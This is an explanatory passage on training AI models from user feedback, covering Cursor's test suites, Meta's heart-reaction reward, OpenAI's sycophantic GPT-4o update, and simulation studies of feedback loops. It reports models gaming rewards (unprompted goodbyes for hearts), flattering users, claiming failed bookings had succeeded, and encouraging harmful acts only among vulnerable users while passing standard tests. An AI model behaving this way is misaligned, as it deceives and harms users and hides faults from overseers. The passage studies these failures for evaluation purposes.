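Cursor also checks each new version of Composer against tasks that don't depend on users' latest reactions. The main suite, CursorBench, comes from Cursor engineers' own sessions with the product. Software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which provides a realistic task and a working solution. The requests are shorter than those in the public tests Cursor examined, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055. The solutions are longer, with a median of 181 changed lines compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, a popular public test.

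For Composer 2, Cursor added tests of specific behaviors, including how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. These tests can detect both when the model asks too many questions and when it makes too many edits, which a single count of surviving code can't do. Cursor grades code quality separately, which covers some faults that users might miss.

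The tasks go out of date as well. Naman Jain (2026) writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company refreshes the suite every few months because developers keep changing how they use agents. The typical task had roughly doubled in size since the first version. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so a developer measuring progress over a year has to run the old and new models on the same version. Because Cursor's engineers may not want the same things as its customers, the company also runs live experiments, which can catch answers that satisfy an automatic grader but are worse to work with.

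### Meta's hearts

Meta used "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a message, as a sign of quality. This is a much less direct test than running a piece of code to see whether it works. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that only about one message in 1,000 received a "Love" reaction.

They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. Users whose rate of leaving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for some differences in first-day use, but people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

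The reward model, called P[Love], estimates the chance that a message will receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million messages, with up to ten turns of conversation for context. They set the share of messages with hearts at 10%. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, so the negatives include both bad answers and good ones that nobody reacted to.

Unlike ordinary preference data, these records don't compare two answers to the same request. In a separate test on public preference data, the researchers kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad, which reduced accuracy at choosing the better answer by only about 3%. But the labels came from people who had judged both answers, so the test doesn't show how much harm the missing reactions do.

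P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, both newer than its training data, it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of Meta's chat model, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But nobody had trained those versions to raise the score, so this result doesn't rule out overoptimisation.

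Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards, each with its own prompts. One measured helpfulness and another safety, and both came from reward models trained on the judgments of paid annotators. The third was P[Love]. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A run took one or two days on 256 processors. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the researchers varied the weight on hearts:

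| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Rate of safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (reported 95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent. Meta assigned users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

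Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little here because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. A drop of 0.07 points means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to a typical request about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%.

The model with the larger weight began saying goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. One high-scoring response to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In conversations with unclear messages, the model sometimes said "bye" at every turn.

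The goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts, though they are the most visible change. If a goodbye still doubled the chance of a heart, the increase in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%. A warmer tone probably explains more. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

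Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in the version with the smaller weight. But goodbyes nearly tripled in that version too, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer asked too many questions and Meta's model asked too few, in both cases because of what the reward left out.

P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, because if the scores are simply added together, a friendly enough goodbye can make up for an unhelpful answer.

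Meta's experiment had one round of training, and the researchers collected no new hearts for a second. They chose hearts because they were linked to whether people came back, but they list optimising for retention as future work and report no retention figures from the A/B test. It is unclear whether people who left more hearts also found the chatbot more useful.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI used a similar signal in an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

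OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

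A new signal can do this without anyone altering the old one. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but suppose the total is a weighted average, with a share $w$ for thumbs:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose the main signal has weight $1-w$ and scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and scores the flattering answer two points higher. The flattering answer earns the higher reward when $2w > 1-w$, which happens once thumbs have more than a third of the weight. Training can greatly amplify small differences in reward, so a modest change in $w$ near one third could produce a very different chatbot.

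Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several suspected causes. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in its own tests. Suppose a frank answer leads a flattering one by one point, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was simpler and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

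The warning signs before release were weak and contradictory:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

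That A/B test wasn't much of an independent check on the thumbs reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests also include thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn approval is likely to score well on such measures whether its answers have improved or just become more agreeable.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully withdrawing the model, which took about 24 hours. Real users helped expose the fault, as Jackson and colleagues would expect, but only after the model had reached a service that 500 million people used each week.

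OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its earlier post, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that. OpenAI now pays contractors to assess real ChatGPT answers for flattery, among other things.

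### When the checks go out of date

One of OpenAI's biggest lessons was that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". This fits the growth in non-work use in ChatGPT's usage records. OpenAI's safety checks were based on an outdated picture of how people used ChatGPT. Personal advice hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

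Outdated tests can hide a fault even when they contain the right kind of question. Suppose 2% of test prompts ask for personal advice, and a new model responds to half of them with harmful flattery. The overall failure rate rises by one percentage point, which is easy to miss. If such requests now make up 10% of what users ask, the true increase is five points. Such flattery is also more serious when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner than when they want a compliment on a spreadsheet.

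Newer reactions from users wouldn't have solved this problem, because the thumbs ratings already came from current users with current requests. OpenAI lacked a current test of whether the answers people liked were good for them.

### What users can judge, and how soon

The products differ in how well a user can judge the result at the moment of reacting:

| Product | When the user reacts | What the user can easily miss | Other checks the company describes |
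|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Within seconds | Bugs that appear later | None for this update |
| Cursor Composer | Usually within an hour | Complexity and other slow faults | Test suites before each release, and monitoring of behaviour |
| Meta AI | On reading the message | False statements and less useful help | Helpfulness and safety rewards, and reading of sample answers |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | On reading the answer | Harmful agreement and bad advice | General tests and expert testers |

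Tab probably has the best conditions for learning from reactions, because a programmer usually knows what they were about to type and can compare it with the suggestion. Composer's users can run the code, though they may miss the most important faults. Someone who asks for personal advice may not see the results for months, and may never learn how different advice would have turned out. People also have trouble judging flattery aimed at them, so waiting longer wouldn't always produce a better rating.

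A company depends more on its other checks when its users' judgment is weaker, and those checks help only if they measure something the users' reactions leave out. Meta's helpfulness score did, and it fell as heart reactions increased. OpenAI's testers also raised doubts that users' reactions didn't capture, but OpenAI gave those doubts less weight than users' approval in the A/B test. Cursor's test suite can stop a release, though it too can miss faults that take months to develop.

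## Simulations of many rounds of feedback, and a test on real chats

A feedback loop may take months to do harm, but most of the experiments described so far covered one round of training or a short live test. Meta did only one round of training on hearts, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days. Cursor's models have been through many rounds, but outsiders can't examine the records.

Researchers mostly use simulations to study where repeated rounds of feedback lead. They can run the same simulated year twice with one thing changed, and they can check every attempt against a known correct outcome, which a company usually can't do. But the results depend on how the simulated users behave.

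### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on their own work from that day. The longest of the 127 runs lasted a simulated year. In most runs, the model worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it received 30 requests, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had up to 15 steps to search, browse and buy. A simulated customer then reacted in words. At night the model trained on the attempts that a *judge* had accepted and a selection of recent ones. An exam of 50 requests that never appeared in training gave it a score from 0 to 100.

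The first experiment compared five conditions over 14 days, starting from a score of about 13:

| Judge | How it decides which attempts to accept | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses the shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Reads the customer's intended reaction without error | 42 |
| Self | The model reviews its own attempt | 27 |
| Self, with the customer's words | The same, but the model also reads the reaction | 23 |
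| None | No training | 14 |

Self-judging did worse over two weeks than a one-week trial would have suggested. On day 7, the self-judging runs averaged 55, not far behind the oracle's 62. By day 14, every one of them scored lower than on day 7, and with so few runs, their remaining lead over no training could be chance.

Longer runs didn't help. Kongsilp did five runs, each a year long, of the version that also reads the customer's words. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6 and ended at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A single year-long run with the oracle finished at 61. Other designs for the trainable part of the model, including some meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline either.

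Before training, the models bought something in only 19% of exam tasks; in the rest, they usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the oracle, they bought something in 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A model that "collapsed" had mostly stopped buying anything. These runs mainly tested the basic skill of completing a purchase, so they may be a poor guide to how subtler skills decay.

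### Thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp then tried using a second small model as the judge. It reads the request and the customer's reaction but not the result. The judge doesn't change during a run, so the model in training can't alter it.

The second version of this reader faced customers who behaved more like people, some of whom gave up politely. Three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three, the reader had accepted one to three polite farewells as praise on the first night. For example, when the model bought nothing for the customer who had asked for loafers, the customer thanked it "so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence.

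The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

Four of its five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four later fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of the examples they learned from were real successes.

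Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded. They may have had too few lessons, about two a day compared with the oracle's 20. Each night's training replays roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson is repeated for about three weeks at two a day, compared with two or three days at 20 a day. That repetition might have narrowed what the model could do. Limiting the oracle to two lessons a day would test this explanation.

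### When the customer can't see the result

In the shop, the simulated customer always knew whether the purchase was right, so Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which another language model plays the customer. Success depends on changes to a database that the customer can't see, such as whether the agent really cancelled a flight.

The third reader interpreted these customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures in which the customer sincerely thanked the agent. That is little better than picking conversations at random. In one run, the model completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so a random selection would have contained about 83% failures.

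Over 30 days, the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4% on the exam. When trained on true outcomes, it still fell to 13%. Those lessons were all correct, but about three-quarters came from airline tasks, which are easier for small models. The model improved on airline tasks and got worse at retail and telecom. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference on airline tasks was much larger, at 2% against 35%.

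The smaller model did slightly better when it learned from thanks than from true outcomes (15% versus 13%). It accepted only about two conversations a day, so it had few chances to learn bad habits.

### How much a bad lesson matters

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that runs with a higher share always finished lower. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can only produce failures, which raise that share. Without the runs judged by the oracle, the correlation was −0.61.

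The first night is better evidence because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could dominate the training. Misreading one polite goodbye wouldn't ruin a model trained on millions of reactions, but if a company's software misread every polite goodbye, collecting more reactions wouldn't fix the problem.

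Kongsilp is the study's only author, the models had just 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and every user was simulated. Kongsilp also designed the shop's customers and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data included an example almost identical to the farewell about the loafers. The third reader's results in the shop are therefore not an independent test. The oracle also differed from the other judges in not letting the model retry rejected attempts.

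### Learning which users to manipulate

In those runs, the customers' politeness misled the judge by accident. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in earlier simulations that a model can also learn to bring about the reactions that earn it a reward.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the updated model talked to more users and trained on their ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The remaining settings involved advice on whether to try something harmful and questions about politics.

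The model had safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and leaving out the dangers of actions that users were considering. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

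Ordinary reward maximisation explains this result. The model gets the highest reward by telling the groups apart, because encouraging everyone would earn bad ratings from 98% of users and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the other 2%. In the main experiment, the background information described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. The researchers report that targeting also appeared when the text didn't call them gullible.

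The therapy conversations lasted one exchange, so this manipulation didn't require the model to plan ahead. Training each answer only for its immediate rating wouldn't have prevented it.

Targeted harm is also hard to find. If a model misbehaves in every conversation with a vulnerable user, and these make up 2% of all conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing them all. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

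Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour didn't fall much. The model did score better on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

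The filter failed partly because it couldn't detect subtle manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still became harmful after training on borderline ones the filter let through.

No real people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful answers, which seems plausible. As evidence from real people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators in that study weren't users the model could get to know, so it doesn't replicate the result. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines a related risk, that models become misaligned when they compete for audiences.

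### Different audiences, different models

Williams and colleagues' model treated two groups differently within one product. If the groups use different products, each company's model might instead move towards the preferences of its own users. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) propose that this could reinforce itself. People choose a chatbot that suits their politics, and their feedback moves it further in that direction, which attracts more people like them.

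The researchers trained pairs of identical models on feedback from two artificial audiences. One was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other was the reverse. They built the feedback from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions and each party's answers. For each of 500 questions, the model wrote eight answers. A synthetic user preferred the one with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers used DPO to train the models on these choices.

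This method exaggerates how united each party is. If 55% of Democrats choose one answer and 45% another, every synthetic Democrat prefers the first whenever both are available.

The test used 160 different questions on which the parties strongly disagree:

| Model | Questions on which the two copies differed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 20.6% |

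Each figure is an average of five runs. In every run, the copy trained mostly on Democratic feedback gave answers that Democrats favoured more, on average. Training is partly random, so the percentages also include differences unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience, which would have shown how large those random differences were.

Lighter training had a much smaller effect. With one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on 5 of 160 questions (3.1%) for Qwen and 6 (3.8%) for Mistral. The larger figures therefore depend on both a very divided audience and fairly strong training.

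Some of the differences extended to new subjects. When the researchers removed an area such as foreign policy from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still differed on about 40% of questions in that area. Mistral's copies showed a consistent political difference mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also gave different answers, but not always in the expected political direction.

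### What pooling changed

Törnberg and colleagues also tested a remedy, using a smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

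Each row is a single run, and chance seems to matter a lot. Another experiment in the same study repeated the first row's settings with a different random seed, and its copies differed on 26.9% of questions. A gap of five points between neighbouring rows therefore means little, but the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is much too large to be noise of that size. The remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of how far two copies drift apart by chance, since both had learned from the same population. The differences after lighter training were no larger, though they came from other models.

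One company can pool feedback from its own users fairly easily. Rival companies would have to share data or agree on a common reference set, and they have commercial reasons not to. Pooling also brings back the problem with using a single score for everyone, since the resulting model may suit neither audience well.

A company could instead serve both groups with one model that still answers each group differently. The researchers tried this by stating the user's party in every training example. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, but Qwen did so for only 3–4%.

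### Would the audiences keep separating?

To see whether the process feeds on itself, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly choose among four models. Users and models have positions from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A user at $x$ chooses a model at $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha|x-z|}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that politics matters more to the choice. Each model then moves towards its audience:

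$$z_{\text{next}} = z + u\,(\bar f - z) - \kappa z$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average feedback from the model's current users, $u$ is how strongly the model responds to it, and $\kappa$ is a pull back towards the centre.

In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and the models largely kept their original left-to-right order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback among the models, the differences hardly grew. People still chose by politics, but the models no longer learned from their own audiences.

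The equations also show roughly when differences grow. Suppose one model starts slightly to the right of the average, by a distance $\delta$. It attracts a few more right-leaning users, so its audience's average position is about $0.41\,\alpha\,\delta$, where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. The model moves further away only if

$$0.41\,\alpha\,u > u + \kappa$$

With the main simulation's values of $u = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, $\alpha$ has to exceed about 2.9. As in performative prediction, the users' response and the model's response matter in combination.

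The researchers based $\alpha$ on their experiment with 1,884 Americans, reported in a separate paper. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points in one task and 20 in another. To turn these gaps into values of $\alpha$, the researchers had to assume how politically different the models seemed to people. Their assumptions give values of about 1, 2, 2 and 4. The main simulation uses 4, the only one of these values above 2.9.

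A habit of returning to the same chatbot makes separation more likely. In the human experiment, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. They may have done so out of habit, or because they still thought it was the best one.

The evidence for each step in the proposed spiral is therefore of a different kind:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Americans' politics predicts which chatbot they choose | Measured on people |
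| Feedback from a divided audience changes a model's answers | Measured on real models, with feedback built from surveys |
| People notice the resulting differences and switch chatbots because of them | Assumed |
| The steps reinforce one another over time | Calculated in the population simulation |

Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing the third step by asking people to choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. They don't claim that commercial chatbots are already separating in this way.

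### The lock-in hypothesis

A single shared chatbot might have the opposite effect and make everyone more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which a model learns people's beliefs and repeats them, people become more confident in them, and the next model learns those more confident beliefs. They call the result *lock-in* when a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, even if it is false.

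In this cycle, the user counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a user has one piece of evidence for a claim and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot later repeats the claim, and the user treats this as a second, independent source. The user now seems twice as sure, and the chatbot learns from this added confidence too.

In their mathematical model, $n$ users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown number. The system gives each user's stated belief a weight $a$, and each user gives the system's belief a weight $b$. If

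$$n\,a\,b > 1$$

the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong value, even though every user keeps receiving accurate new evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

The condition looks easier to meet as $n$ grows, but Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. The result also holds only if users never realise that the chatbot has learned from them. The model leaves out fact-checking and training on other sources, both of which could prevent lock-in.

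The researchers also simulated the cycle in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an authority they all consulted. The authority knew only what the group believed. On each of four topics, the group's views narrowed until nearly everyone was close to one extreme. But the same model played everyone, so its own biases may have contributed. The instructions also told the simulated people how far to trust the authority.

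Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users are less sycophantic than the models they talk to, while simulated users are more sycophantic than the models. The simulated users' agreement jumps at their first reply and keeps rising. A feedback loop that depends on people agreeing with a chatbot could therefore look faster or stronger in a simulation than it would be with real people.

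Better simulators may reduce this problem. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on records of real conversations to produce private reactions and ratings as well as messages. These simulated users were more realistic than language models that were only instructed to act like users. But records of past conversations can't show how people would change after a year with a model that nobody has released yet.

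### Looking for lock-in in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the cycle in about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat, which came from 167,000 users over roughly a year. They reasoned that if newer models reinforce existing ideas, people's messages should become less varied, and variety should fall faster when a new version arrives.

To measure variety, a language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". The researchers arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main measure is

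$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. If the concepts are always unrelated, the smallest such branch is the whole tree and $D = 1$. If they are always identical, $D = 0$. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

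Overall, variety on these topics fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some people may have discovered more uses for the chatbot, which would work against lock-in.

The second test looked for a *kink*, a sudden change in the slope of the trend, on the three dates when WildChat switched to a new version and there was enough data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each time. The researchers' other measures were less consistent. For the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six showed a statistically significant downturn, and one pointed slightly upwards.

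A kink on the right date is more informative than a long decline, since most other influences change gradually. But several explanations besides lock-in could produce one:

- **The new version behaved differently.** If it refused more political questions or gave shorter answers, people might ask about fewer topics. This could happen even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users.
- **Different people arrived.** A new version may attract programmers or enthusiasts who want to try it.
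- **Programs sent some of the requests.** The researchers removed nearly 98,000 conversations that shared their opening characters with more than 75 others. With these included, the evidence for lock-in looked stronger, so automated traffic can imitate the effect. Templates with more varied openings could have escaped the filter.

To check whether new users explained the result, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's usual variety, the date, the language and other factors. Variety was lower after more updates on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two ($p = 0.030$ and $p = 0.035$), and not on the main measure ($p = 0.07$). Neither significant result would survive a strict correction for running six tests. Some of the users counted as one person may also be several people who share an internet address.

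The test also assumes that the new versions learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the training data contained. The researchers argue that WildChat needn't have been part of that data, as long as its users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot makes that resemblance doubtful.

Talking about fewer subjects also isn't the same as holding fewer opinions. Someone may stop asking about religion because the chatbot's answers are dull, or ask about it every day and change their mind.

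Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. A company could give a new version to a random half of its users for several months, which would separate the version's effect from changes in the user base. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers but not others. Both the company and the researchers would need to ask people directly what they believe, before and after the experiment. To test the whole feedback loop, a company would then have to train two new models, each on feedback from one half of its users, and see whether they differ.
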